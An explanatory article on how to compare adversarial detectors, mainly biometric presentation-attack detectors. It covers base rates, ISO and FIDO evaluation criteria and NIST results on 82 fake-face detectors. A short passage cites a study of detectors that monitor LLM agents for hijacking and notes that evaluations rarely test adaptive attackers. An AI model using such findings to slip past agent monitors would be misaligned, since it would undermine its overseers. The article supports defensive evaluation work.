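# Choosing adversarial detectors: robustness across attackers versus performance against one known attacker

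## Detectors, attackers and the errors that are compared

An adversarial detector inspects inputs and flags those that an adversary has made to deceive or do harm. Banks use detectors against fake faces, call centres against synthetic voices, antivirus firms against malware, and AI companies against harmful requests to their language models. No detector works equally well against every attack. One may stop nearly all attacks of the kind its builders studied but miss many others, while another performs passably against all of them, so a defender with money for only one has to choose between the two.

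In 2025, the Dutch bank ABN AMRO faced the same kind of attack repeatedly. The bank asks people opening an account to submit a photo of an identity document and then a selfie to verify it. One man passed this check 46 times with doctored images of his own face, according to DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026). The documents came from social media and from people who had answered an advertisement for a flat in Amsterdam. The scheme was discovered only because one application paired a woman's document with a man's face. By the time the court sentenced him to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended, the count had risen to 47 accounts, according to Drimble's *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto´s vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026).

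A bank in that position could buy a specialised detector, built or tuned for a single known kind of attack, here doctored selfies. Or it could buy a general detector, which recognises doctored selfies less well but also picks up printed photos, silicone masks and perhaps forgeries that nobody has sent the bank yet. The argument for specialising is that this fraud certainly happens, since the bank has just suffered it. But fraudsters also use other methods, which grow at different rates. In the Netherlands, fraudulent bank transfers rose by 55% in 2025, to 129,000, while card fraud rose by a little over a quarter, to 514,000 cases, according to the Dutch central bank's *More fraud in payments in 2025* (DNB, 2026). Transfers made up a fifth of the cases and three quarters of the money.

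Even a general detector can't catch attacks that don't appear in its inputs. McConvey (2026), in *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud*, reported that the Italian bank Fideuram lost €95 million to AI impersonation, and a selfie check cannot detect fraudulent messages. The two products are therefore worth comparing only on attacks that would show up in the inputs they both read.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

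Most detectors give each input a score that is higher the more the input looks like an attack, then flag the input if its score reaches a threshold. The detector's design and training determine how it scores inputs, and the defender can usually change the threshold.

A detector's miss rate is the share of attacks it fails to flag, and its false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate inputs it flags. In biometrics, these are called APCER and BPCER respectively. A detector that misses 10% of attacks has a detection rate of 90%. Lowering the threshold makes a detector flag more attacks and more legitimate inputs, so misses fall and false alarms rise. The invented counts below show this for two detectors, each tested on 1,000 fake selfies and 10,000 genuine ones.

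| Threshold | Detector A: attacks missed | Detector A: false alarms | Detector B: attacks missed | Detector B: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 300 (30%) | 10 (0.1%) | 250 (25%) | 100 (1%) |
| 0.7 | 100 (10%) | 100 (1%) | 120 (12%) | 500 (5%) |
| 0.5 | 40 (4%) | 500 (5%) | 60 (6%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| 0.3 | 10 (1%) | 2,000 (20%) | 20 (2%) | 3,000 (30%) |

Lowering detector A's threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 stops 60 more fakes but turns away 400 more honest customers. Whether that is a good trade depends on the cost of a fraud and the cost of turning away an honest customer, neither of which is a property of the detector.

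The table also shows why detectors need to be compared at the same false-alarm rate. At a rate of 1%, A misses 10% of the fakes and B misses 25%. With A's threshold at 0.7 and B's at 0.5, B looks better because it misses 6% against A's 10%, but it flags ten times as many genuine customers as A. Using the same threshold for both doesn't make the comparison fair, because 0.7 on one detector's scale has no fixed relation to 0.7 on another's.

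One way to compare detectors without picking a threshold is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from strictest to loosest. The area under the curve, the AUROC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen legitimate input. It is 50% for guessing and 100% for a perfect ordering. But the area covers every false-alarm rate, including rates such as 30% or 60% at which no bank would operate, so two detectors with the same AUROC can have very different detection rates at a 1% false-alarm rate. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), a catalogue of pitfalls in security research, therefore recommends comparing the curves only up to a workable false-alarm rate and computing the area over that part.

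### Rare attacks

How low a workable rate has to be depends mostly on how rare attacks are. Take a million inputs of which one in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. There are 100 attacks, and the detector flags 99 of them. There are 999,900 legitimate inputs, and it flags 9,999 of those. Of the 10,098 flags, 99 point to a real attack, which is about one in a hundred. In general, if *p* is the share of inputs that are attacks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

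share of flags that are real = *p·d* / (*p·d* + (1 − *p*)·*f*).

This share is the detector's precision. Most people guess far too high at first because they overlook *p*, the base rate. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) uses the same numbers for a medical test, then considers a small computer network that writes a million log records a day, about 20 of them affected by an intrusion. With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, two thirds of the alarms are real. Cutting the detection rate to 70% lowers that share only to 58%, but raising the false-alarm rate to one in 1,000 lowers it to 2%, even with perfect detection. Axelsson thought staff would stop believing a system well before precision fell that low, perhaps once half its alarms were false, though the evidence came from power stations and paper mills because nobody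 had tested this in computer security.

Real base rates can be as low as the textbook one. DNB counted 7 fraudulent payments in every 100,000, or around 1,800 among the 27 million that the Dutch make each day. A detector with the 99% and 1% of the example would raise some 270,000 false alarms a day to find them. (The count covers only fraud that payment providers recognised, so the true rate is probably somewhat higher.)

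Published tests seldom resemble this. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read AI agents' activity logs for signs that an attacker has taken them over. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. In their own experiments, a detector with a respectable AUROC of 87.9% had a precision of 7.6% when 2% of sessions were attacks, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. Its precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% when only the proportion of legitimate sessions that looked suspicious was changed. A false-alarm rate therefore depends on the honest users as much as on the detector, and a bank should measure it on its own customers.

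The rarity of attacks limits every detector on the shortlist in the same way. Once the bank has set the false-alarm rate it can tolerate, it will face nearly the same number of false alarms whichever detector it buys. That leaves the bank to compare the attacks each detector misses, which depend on the attacker.

### What "a stronger attacker" can mean

In work on altered images, an attack's strength usually means the size of the change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, describes the standard set-up, in which the tester caps how much the attacker may change an image, for instance by limiting the change to any single pixel. A looser cap makes it easier to fool the image classifier, but not always the detector. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) points out that a larger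 change may also be more detectable. A forger who repaints more of a selfie may match the stolen passport better but leave more traces of the repainting. A defender who tests only the largest changes may therefore miss the detector's worst result.

Strength can also mean the attacker's knowledge of the detector, which ranges from none to a complete copy, or the attacker's resources, such as money, computing time or number of attempts. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness on Document Image Classification* (2023) defines the strength of some attacks as the number of queries the adversary can make to the model. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) treats computational effort as separate from knowledge and from limits on the change.

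What attackers can change, what they know and how often they can try may vary independently. A dishonest employee may know everything about a bank's face check but have only one chance to use that knowledge, while a gang that knows nothing about the check can submit ten thousand applications and profit from the few that succeed. A statement that a detector "misses 5% of attacks" is therefore incomplete without all three details about the attackers. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, similarly notes that attack success rates cannot be compared directly when the assumptions about the attacker differ.

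An attack type, which is separate from all of these, is a family of attacks that share a method, such as printed photos or silicone masks. *Position* (Dai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the set of alterations open to an attacker by two parameters, a type and a strength. In its example, the type is a change limited by the straight-line distance between the original image and the altered one, and the strength is the distance allowed, say 0.5. Raising the limit to 1.0 gives a stronger attack of the same type. Pasting a patch over one corner of the image is a different type. Attacks of one type can be ranked by strength, but there is no such ranking between a mask and a printed photo, so a good result against masks does not guarantee a good result against photos.

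### Known, unseen and adaptive

An attack is known if the defender had examples of its type when building the detector or setting its threshold, and unseen otherwise. Even an old method can be unseen. For example, printed photos are as old as face recognition, but they are an unseen attack for a detector whose makers collected only masks. Testers can easily spoil a test of unseen attacks by accident if they use the test examples to choose the threshold, because those attacks then count as known.

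Attackers can use unseen attacks that other people developed. *Position* and *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) both start from the fact that new attack types keep appearing after a system is deployed. In the later paper's example, an organisation deploys a system defended against every attack type it knows of, and a research group later publishes a new one that anyone who reads the publication can use.

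An adaptive attacker changes method in response to the detector. The attacker may adjust a known kind of forgery until its score drops below the threshold, or may switch to another type of attack. European payment fraud is an example of the second. The EBA, the European Union's banking authority, and the European Central Bank found that payments with strong authentication, the extra identity check that EU law requires, generally suffered less fraud. The EBA also found fraudsters manipulating legitimate users into authenticating the fraudulent payments themselves.

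Attackers who adapt undermine the usual way of measuring a miss rate, which is to run the detector on a fixed sample and count the misses. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A tester who tries a million random inputs has less than a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, but an adversary searches for one deliberately. Carlini and colleagues therefore regard a defence's success against attacks that take no account of it as necessary but far from sufficient. Few testers go further, and only one of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited included adaptive attackers.

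### Specialised and general detectors

The choice between a specialised and a general detector predates the current boom in machine learning. Axelsson described two schools of intrusion detection. Signature detection looks for patterns that its designers have listed in advance as hostile. It is quick and reliable on those patterns but works poorly on anything else. Anomaly detection learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it, so it may catch new attacks. Developers can also build a general detector by training it on examples of many attack types, in the hope that it will detect other types too.

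Early evidence showed weaknesses in both specialised and general detectors. In an evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency, the entrants were all signature-based, and their detection rates fell sharply on attacks they had not met before. The two anomaly detectors from another study that Axelsson reviewed raised false alarms at least ten times as often as the log-file example allowed, while the best DARPA entrant came close to that limit. At the same false-alarm rate, the anomaly detectors would therefore miss more attacks. The defender usually has to choose between a general detector that performs somewhat worse on the known attack and a specialised one that performs worse on all others by an unknown amount. How much each loss matters depends on whether the defender cares about the average, the worst case or the regret of having bought the wrong product.

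A detector's rank on familiar tools also does not predict its rank on unfamiliar ones. Abbasi and colleagues varied how many of the software tools in their test logs had also appeared in training. The order of the detectors began to change when about half of the tool calls involved familiar tools, and it reversed when the share was lower. The tools were new but the attack methods were not, so the result bears on unseen attacks only by analogy. The order changed because some detectors had learned to rely on tool names, and training had not prepared them for unfamiliar names. The reversal largely disappeared when the researchers hid some of the names at random during training.

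## Two detectors in a biometric testing standard: average, worst case and regret

The introduction to ISO/IEC 30107-3 (ISO, 2023), the international standard for testing biometric detectors, compares two imaginary products. Both try to stop presentation attacks, in which someone holds a fake, such as a printed photo or a gelatin fingerprint, up to the sensor. A laboratory tries ten types of fake on each product, 100 times per type. System 1 stops every fake of the first nine types and none of the tenth, so it stops 90% overall. System 2 stops 85% of the fakes of each type.

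For a security analysis, ISO ranks System 1 below System 2, even though System 1 has the higher total. Once attackers learned about the tenth type, they could use it every time and always get past System 1. But if something keeps them from using it, ISO prefers System 1, because it stops the other nine types, while all ten sometimes get past System 2.

A guard could make an attack unavailable. ISO counts the degree of supervision as part of an attack type, and a border guard would probably notice a traveller in a silicone mask. Nobody watches a bank's customer take a selfie at home, so a bank can seldom assume that an attack is unavailable. The bank has to decide how much the tenth type should count, and the average-case, worst-case and regret criteria give different answers. ISO gives no false-alarm rates, so for the figures below we assume that both systems flag the same share of honest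 users.

| | Misses, types 1–9 | Misses, type 10 | Average, all types equally common | Highest miss rate | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 0% | 100% | 10% | 100% | 85 points |
| System 2 | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15 points |

### The average-case criterion

The average-case criterion picks the detector with the lowest miss rate averaged over the attacker mix. If *wᵢ* is the share of attacks that are of type *i*, and *mᵢ* is the detector's miss rate against that type, then

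average miss rate = *w*₁·*m*₁ + *w*₂·*m*₂ + … + *w*₁₀·*m*₁₀.

System 1 misses every attack of the tenth type and no others, so its average miss rate is that type's share of attacks, *p*. System 2 misses 15% of attacks whatever the mix. System 1 therefore has the lower average miss rate only when *p* is below 15%. In the laboratory's test *p* is 10%, so System 1 gets the higher total.

The same calculation works for any pair of detectors with this pattern. Suppose one detector's miss rate is lower by *g* on most types and higher by *h* on the remaining type. The two tie when *g*·(1 − *p*) = *h*·*p*, which gives

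break-even share = *g* / (*g* + *h*).

For ISO's example this is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.85), or 15%. If System 1 missed 5% of attacks of the first nine types instead of none, *g* would fall to 0.10 and the break-even share to 10.5%, so System 1 would barely win the laboratory's test.

When every type gets equal weight, the result depends on how finely the laboratory divides the types. The FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), an industry association's certification rules for phones and online identity checks, treats photos from each make and model of printer as a separate type. If ISO's hypothetical laboratory had counted two recipes of the tenth type as separate types, System 1 would have missed two types out of eleven, or 18%, and scored worse than System 2, even though neither product had changed. Weighting by money can have the same effect. If the tenth type made up 10% of attacks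 but each success cost the bank twice as much as any other, it would account for 18% of the potential losses.

A bank could try to estimate *p* from its fraud records, but attackers control the mix of attack types and can change it once the new detector is running. Records from before the purchase show which attacks worked against the old detector. Later records would be even more misleading because System 1 never flags the tenth type, so a bank that counted only flagged attacks would estimate *p* as zero even if every successful fraudster was using that type.

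### Attackers who look for the weakest spot

Suppose a share *a* of attackers are adaptive and always use whichever type the detector handles worst, while the rest choose evenly among the ten types. Every adaptive attacker gets past System 1, along with a tenth of the others, so

System 1's miss rate = *a* + 0.1·(1 − *a*) = 0.1 + 0.9·*a*.

System 2 has no weakest spot, so it still misses 15%. The two systems tie when 0.9·*a* = 0.05, which is when about 5.6% of attackers, or one in 18, are adaptive. Above that share, the average-case choice reverses.

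That figure depends on what the other attackers do. If they never used the tenth type, perhaps because few people had heard of it, the adaptive share would have to reach 15% before System 2 became the better choice. If 5% of them used it, the adaptive share would have to reach 10.5%.

An attacker who tries each of the ten types once against System 1 is certain to find the one that works. For products such as phones, the FIDO Alliance assumes that attackers can easily buy one to practise on. A bank's selfie check runs on the bank's own servers, so attackers would have to experiment on the live system, where the bank may notice nine failed attempts. But once one attacker has found the type that works, they can tell the others.

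### The worst-case criterion

The worst-case criterion ignores the mix and picks the detector whose highest miss rate is lowest:

worst-case miss rate = the largest of *m*₁, *m*₂, …, *m*₁₀.

This gives 100% for System 1 and 15% for System 2, so System 2 is much better by this criterion. The adaptive-attacker formula gives the same figures when *a* is 100%. Using this criterion therefore means assuming that every attacker knows the detector's weakest spot and can exploit it.

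ISO defends a similar assumption about the quality of fakes. Without a model of attackers' skill, ISO considers it valid, at least in a security evaluation, to assume that attackers always use the best possible fakes. The test then guarantees a minimum detection rate, though only for the attacks tested, and the laboratory needs fewer trials. The worst-case criterion also avoids the problem of how to divide attacks into types, since splitting the tenth type into two recipes that both defeat System 1 leaves that system's highest miss rate at 100%.

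Its weakness is that the answer depends on which attacks are on the list. Adding a type can raise a detector's highest miss rate but never lower it. Suppose the laboratory adds a mask that gets past both systems every time. Even if no criminal ever makes such a mask, both systems now have a highest miss rate of 100%, and the criterion can't separate them, although System 2 is still far better against the tenth type.

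A hard attack type can also decide the worst-case comparison even when the two systems differ little on it. Suppose System 2 misses 95% of the tenth type instead of 15%. Its highest miss rate is still below System 1's 100%, so it is still the worst-case choice. But the bank would give up 15 percentage points of detection on each of the other nine types to gain 5 points on the tenth. That lowers the average miss rate only if the tenth type makes up more than 75% of attacks.

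The people who draw up the list therefore have a lot of influence. In a related standard on security evaluation, ISO (2020) leaves the choice of standard attack types to a certification body or a technical community. If neither has specified any, the product's developer prepares the fakes and supplies them to the evaluator. The evaluator must also create further fakes for a separate round of penetration testing, which limits the developer's control. When ISO revised its companion standard for mobile devices, it raised the recommended minimum number of attack types from three to six.

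### Regret

Regret measures how much worse a detector does against a type than the best available detector for that type:

regret against type *i* = *mᵢ* − the lowest *mᵢ* of any available detector.

System 1 is the better detector against the first nine types, where System 2's regret is 15 points. System 2 is better against the tenth type, missing 15% of attacks while System 1 misses 100%, so System 1's regret is 85 points. A bank that wants to minimize its largest regret would choose System 2.

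Here regret and the worst-case criterion favour the same system, but they favour different systems in the variation where System 2 misses 95% of the tenth attack type. System 1's largest regret is then only 5 points, against 15 for System 2, so regret favours System 1. The bank loses little by choosing System 1, because System 2 also rarely stops the attack that System 1 fails against.

With only these two detectors, the largest regrets are *g* and *h* from the break-even formula. Choosing the detector with the smaller one gives the same result as the average-case criterion would if the tenth type made up half of all attacks. That is a high share for one type among ten, so minimizing the largest regret is still cautious, though less so than using the worst case.

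The main objection is that a third product can change the ranking of the first two. In the same variation, suppose a vendor starts selling System 3, which stops every attack of the tenth type and nothing else. System 1's regret against the tenth type rises from 5 points to 100, and System 2's from 0 to 95. System 3's largest regret is 100 points, because it misses the other nine types. System 2's largest regret is now the lowest of the three, so the bank switches from System 1 to System 2 because of a product it doesn't buy. Yet the bank will lose exactly as much money to fraud with either system as it would have lost before System 3 appeared. One could reply that System 3 proves the tenth type to be detectable, which makes missing it less excusable.

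Calculating regret also requires every rival product's miss rate for each attack type, which buyers often lack. Under the FIDO Alliance's rules, the laboratory sends its report to the vendor and to FIDO, and only the vendor may share it with others. Even if buyers get the reports, those from different laboratories may not be comparable, since ISO warns that another laboratory will not necessarily reproduce the same error rates. The best basis for calculating regret is a single test of many products on the same attacks. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports one such test of face detectors, run for NIST, the US standards institute.

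### Why ISO rates each type separately

ISO's definition of the miss rate covers only attacks "using the same presentation attack instrument (PAI) species". A species is a set of attack instruments made by one method, such as gelatin fingerprints made from different people's prints.

ISO contrasts this with ordinary tests of whether a system recognises people, where adding or replacing volunteers shouldn't change the error rates much. Miss rates can vary greatly between species of fake, so an overall figure depends on which species the laboratory included. Attackers can also choose which species to use, while honest users have to present their own faces.

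To summarise several types in one figure, ISO defines the miss rate "at the given attack potential" as the rate for the most successful species within a given class of difficulty. ISO's security-evaluation standard requires laboratories to report the error rate of each tested species separately, with the highest as the main indicator of how well the product detects the given species. This is the worst-case criterion, and a laboratory following it would report ten rates for System 1 and give 100% as the main one.

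Researchers have not always calculated the figure this way. *Deep Models and Shortwave Infrared Information to Detect Face Presentation Attacks* (2020) notes that the standard treats each attack type separately, but the paper pools them, defining the miss rate as accepted attacks divided by all attacks. *Unseen Face Presentation Attack Detection Using Class-Specific Sparse One-Class Multiple Kernel Fusion* (2019) uses the highest miss rate for any attack type. Both papers define the same summary score, the mean of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, so a lower score is better. If both of ISO's systems had a false-alarm rate of 1%, the pooled miss rate would give System 1 a score of 5.5% and System 2 a score of 8%. The highest miss rate would give them 50.5% and 8%. Because the two definitions rank the systems in opposite order, a reader who compared scores without checking the definition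 could easily buy the wrong product.

Busch (2024), who convenes one of ISO's working groups on biometrics, advises against such averages in *Presentation Attack Detection*. Busch recommends fixing the miss rate for the most successful species and reporting the resulting false-alarm rate. "BPCER20", for example, is the false-alarm rate when one in 20 attacks of that species gets through. To measure its BPCER20, System 1 would need a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the tenth type. If those fakes scored much like real faces, the system would also turn away many honest customers, so the weakness would show up as false alarms.

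Certification can also combine criteria. For online identity checks, FIDO Alliance requires laboratories to try 14 types of fake, with fakes of 15 people for each type and ten attempts per fake. The product may accept at most 7% of any one type, or 10 attempts out of 150, and at most 4% of all attempts, or 84 out of 2,100. A product that accepted 30% of one type and nothing else would average about 2% and fail only the first limit. One that accepted 6% of every type would fail only the second. (These are not pure miss rates. FIDO counts an error only when the whole system accepts the fake, which must also look enough like the right person.)

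A product can exceed the per-type limit by chance. If its true acceptance rate were 4% for every type and the attempts were independent, it would have about a 43% chance of exceeding the limit on at least one of the 14 types. FIDO expects vendors to allow for this variation by building products that do much better than the limits require. The highest of many measured rates partly reflects bad luck, so a small difference between two products' highest rates means little to a buyer.

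### New materials

More trials can reduce this kind of uncertainty, but only for the species a laboratory tests. ISO gives fingerprints as an example. Any material or mixture that can carry a fingerprint pattern might fool a sensor, and its age, thickness, moisture, temperature and mixing ratio can all affect the detector. ISO estimates that current materials alone would easily yield tens of thousands of species, and that a proper statistical analysis would take hundreds of thousands of trials. Even then, the error rates would not apply to new materials.

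A laboratory cannot test a representative sample of attacks because nobody can list them all. It chooses from the materials it knows about, and an attacker may look for others precisely because laboratories have not tried them. The uniform 85% that makes System 2 attractive therefore applies only to the ten types tested. It may suggest that System 2 responds to something that fakes have in common, but an eleventh type could still defeat it completely.

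Results for a tested species are uncertain too. ISO treats any miss rate above zero as proof only that the fake can succeed, because a more practised tester might get a higher rate with the same material. Crude fakes often fail at the image-capture or quality check, before they reach the detector, so a clumsy tester can make a detector look good without testing it. In a 2023 comment to NIST, the Biometrics Security iTC, a technical community that publishes attack recipes for laboratories, pointed out that ISO's standard requires laboratories to report how they made their fakes but gives no instructions for making them.

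### Attack potential

No laboratory can test every attack, so evaluators limit the list of attacks by difficulty. ISO defines attack potential as the capability to attack a product, given the attacker's "knowledge, proficiency, resources and motivation". The FIDO Alliance starts with six factors: the time an attack takes, the expertise it needs, knowledge of the product, access to the product, equipment, and access to the victim's biometric data. It drops knowledge of the product and access to it, which it assumes attackers can get easily, and sorts attacks into three levels by the other four.

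| Level | Time | Expertise | Equipment | Examples for faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Under a day | Layperson | Standard | Printed photo; photo on a phone; cheap deepfake video from one photo |
| B | Under seven days | Proficient | Standard or specialised | Paper mask; video of the victim; cheap deepfake video from several images |
| C | Over seven days | Expert | Specialised or custom-made | Silicone mask; 3D-printed face; more sophisticated deepfake video |

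FIDO's laboratories test six types from Level A and eight from Level B, but none from Level C. If System 1's tenth type were a silicone mask, they would not test it. System 1 would then have a worst-case miss rate of 0%, against 15% for System 2, and would rank first on all three criteria. Leaving out Level C has the same effect on the ranking as ISO's condition that attackers cannot use the tenth type. But some attackers will find a difficult attack worth the effort.

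How many will do so depends partly on the detector. According to Busch, a custom silicone mask cost more than $3,000 in 2018. Suppose a mask costs $3,000 and the attacker gets one attempt with it. Against System 1, which never stops the mask, the fraud is profitable if a successful attack brings in more than $3,000. Against System 2, which lets the mask through 15% of the time, a successful attack has to bring in more than $20,000 for the fraud to be profitable on average. A bank whose accounts give access to large loans should therefore keep masks on its list, while one that offers only small prepaid accounts has a better case for leaving them out.

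Attacks also get easier over time. An expert may need weeks to work out an attack that a beginner can then copy in an afternoon. The European framework that FIDO took its six factors from scores these two phases separately. FIDO's three levels do not, though FIDO expects to move attacks between levels as knowledge of them spreads. Others have begun to test against stronger attackers. In 2023 the Biometrics Security iTC's recipes covered only basic attack potential, but it was starting work on a harder set. In 2026 Biometric Update's *Level 3 biometric PAD tests are spiking* reported a rise in tests at a more demanding level.

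The list omits injection attacks, whatever their difficulty, because ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers only attacks at the sensor. In an injection attack, the fraudster bypasses the camera and feeds an image or video file directly into the system. FIDO's 2025 rules require vendors of online identity checks to document their protections against injection, but the laboratory only checks that documentation and does not measure a miss rate. A bank that has lost money to injected selfies therefore cannot use these test results to choose between System 1 and System 2, whichever criterion it prefers.

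## Fake faces: 82 detectors tested on nine kinds of attack

Real detectors have gaps similar to those of ISO's two imaginary systems. In early 2023, 45 developers sent NIST a total of 82 fake-face detectors, and Ngan and colleagues ran all of them on the same images. Their report, NIST IR 8491, came out in September 2023. The test used about 20,000 attacks of nine types and 21,000 genuine faces, nearly all of them still photos.

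The test had two tasks. In the impersonation task, the attacker tries to look like a specific person, for example to get into that person's bank account. In the hiding task, the attacker only wants to avoid recognition, like a card counter banned from a casino. NIST tested all 82 detectors on impersonation and 27 of them on hiding as well. It used five of the nine attack types for impersonation and all nine for hiding, since anyone who passes for somebody else also hides their own identity.

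Every detector was software that judged a finished picture, so none could control the camera, use an infrared sensor or ask the user to turn their head. NIST set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the genuine faces, and the table gives the lowest miss rate any detector then achieved. NIST has not said what types 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 are.

| Attack type | Impersonation: best detector | Miss rate | Hiding: best detector | Miss rate |
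|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | kakao-001 | 7% | kakao-001 | 13% |
| 2 | not tested | – | kakao-001 | 12% |
| 3: silicone mask | stcon-001 | 0% | onfido-000 | 5% |
| 4 | cyberlink-002 | 13% | kasikornlabs-000 and -001 | 62% |
| 5 | not tested | – | kakao-001 | 0% |
| 6: protective face mask | not tested | – | rankone-000 and -001 | 0% |
| 7 | cyberlink-002 | 1.2% | kakao-001 | 14% |
| 8: photo on paper or a screen | alice-001, idemia-011, idrnd-000 and -001 | 0% | kakao-000 | 0.9% |
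| 8, cropped | idrnd-001 | 0.5% | onfido-001 | 6% |
| 9 | not tested | – | kasikornlabs-000 | 5.2% |

No detector did best on every type of attack. For impersonation, a different developer's detector did best on each of type 1, silicone masks and type 4. The detector that did best on type 1, kakao-001, missed 49% of the silicone masks and 66% of type 4. Some developers' detectors could catch two or three types, "but none caught them all", Ngan said in NIST's *What's Wrong With This Picture?*.

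The leaders are also far from typical. At the same 1% false-alarm rate, half of the 82 detectors missed at least 90% of type 1 attacks, and half missed at least 92% of type 4. Even for ordinary photos, probably the easiest fake to make, half missed at least 41%. A buyer who picked a product at random would be unlikely to get useful protection against most of these attacks.

A detector that does well at one task can do badly at the other, even on the same fakes. CyberLink's cyberlink-002 missed 13% of type 4 attacks when looking for impersonation and 63% when looking for people hiding their identity. For silicone masks, its miss rate rose from 1% to 60%. Ngan and colleagues took such differences as evidence that developers had built the two functions to target different attacks.

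Some of the zeros in the table are based on few images. The test had 207 pictures of silicone masks, and stcon-001 detected them all. NIST reports a miss rate of 0% with a margin of error of zero, because it estimated margins by resampling the test images, and resampling a set with no misses always gives no misses. If the 207 attempts were independent, a true miss rate of up to about 1.4% would still be consistent with this result at the 95% level.

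### Photos without edges

In the ordinary photo attack, someone holds a print or a tablet up to the camera, so the frame and usually their hands are visible. NIST also tested pictures zoomed in so far that neither showed. The method of attack is the same, and a fraudster might get the same effect by holding the photo closer to the camera.

Four detectors caught every ordinary photo in the impersonation task. On the cropped photos, idrnd-001 missed 0.5%, idrnd-000 1.1%, idemia-011 2.8% and alice-001 22%. The increase was larger for cyberlink-002, which missed 1.6% of the ordinary photos and 60% of the cropped ones. It probably relied on frames and hands as much as on signs of print or pixels in the face itself. Ngan and colleagues wrote that errors rose for all detectors, but their appendix contains exceptions, such as veridas-001, which missed 45% of the ordinary photos and 27% of the cropped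 ones.

A miss rate for "photo attacks" is therefore not very informative unless the tester also reports how the attacker held the photo. A buyer can easily check whether this matters for a product by taking an attack it stops every time and changing the framing.

### Three criteria, three winners

The appendix to the NIST report gives every detector's miss rate on every attack type, the figures a buyer needs to calculate regret. The next table shows the miss rates of cyberlink-002 and the two detectors from the company ID R&D on the impersonation task, again at 1% false alarms. We calculated the averages and regrets from NIST's rounded figures, weighting the six rows equally.

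| Attack type | Lowest of all 82 | cyberlink-002 | idrnd-000 | idrnd-001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 18% | 12% | 10% |
| 3: silicone mask | 0% | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| 4 | 13% | 13% | 47% | 42% |
| 7 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 33% | 42% |
| 8: photo | 0% | 1.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 8, cropped | 0.5% | 60% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Average | 3.6% | 15.8% | 16.0% | 16.1% |
| Highest miss rate | 13% | 60% | 47% | 42% |
| Largest regret | – | 59.5 points | 34 points | 40.8 points |

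Of the 82 detectors, cyberlink-002 has the best average, idrnd-001 has the best worst case, and idrnd-000 has the lowest regret. Although idrnd-000 misses 47% of type 4 attacks, even the best detector misses 13% of them. The regret for idrnd-000 is therefore lower than for idrnd-001, which misses 42% of type 7 attacks when another detector catches nearly all of them.

The three detectors are effectively tied on average, since their averages differ by at most 0.3 points and NIST's margins of error reach 4 points for type 4. The 5-point gap between the ID R&D detectors on type 4 could also be due to chance, but the 18-point gap between cyberlink-002's highest miss rate and idrnd-001's is too large for that.

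The choice depends mostly on the cropped photos. Without that row, cyberlink-002 is best on all three criteria. It averages 7.0%, against 19.0% and 19.2% for the other two, and its highest miss rate is 18%. If the remaining five rows are weighted equally, cyberlink-002 has the lower average miss rate as long as cropped photos make up less than about 17% of attacks, according to the break-even formula from the previous section. The averages in the table are so close because cropped photos are one row in six, or 16.7%. A bank that lets customers take selfies at home should probably expect a higher share, because a photo held close to the camera costs almost nothing.

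Merging the two rows for photos would also change the worst-case choice. The test had 1,417 pictures of each kind, so cyberlink-002's miss rate on all photos would be about 31%. That would be its highest miss rate, and it would then beat both ID R&D detectors by the worst-case criterion. ISO's System 1 missed both halves of the split type, but cyberlink-002 stops only one, so here the worst case depends on the tester's categories too.

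The ranking also depends on whether the detector gets a still or a video. NIST had 79 impersonation attacks in both forms. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, hyperverge-002 had to flag every genuine user when given stills, but only 7% of them when given videos. kakao-001 did worse on videos. At a 1% false alarm rate, its miss rate rose from 1% on stills to 4% on videos, although with so few attacks that amounts to two or three more misses.

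### Which error to hold at 1%

A tester can fix false alarms at 1% and compare misses, or fix misses at 1% and compare false alarms. Ngan and colleagues report both. They call the first measure convenience-focused and recommend it where the operator can't turn away many honest users and fraud is rare or does little harm, as at automated passport gates. The second, which they call security-focused, suits operators who can accept turning away honest users because each fraud is expensive, as with access to bank accounts.

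The best detector often depends on which of the two measures is used. In the hiding task, kasikornlabs-000 and its sibling had the lowest miss rate on type 4 at 1% false alarms, 62%. If the operator allows only 1% of type 4 attacks to be missed, aware-001 flags the fewest genuine faces of any detector, 19.1%, while kasikornlabs-000 flags 45.2%. But aware-001 misses every type 4 attack when false alarms are limited to 1%.

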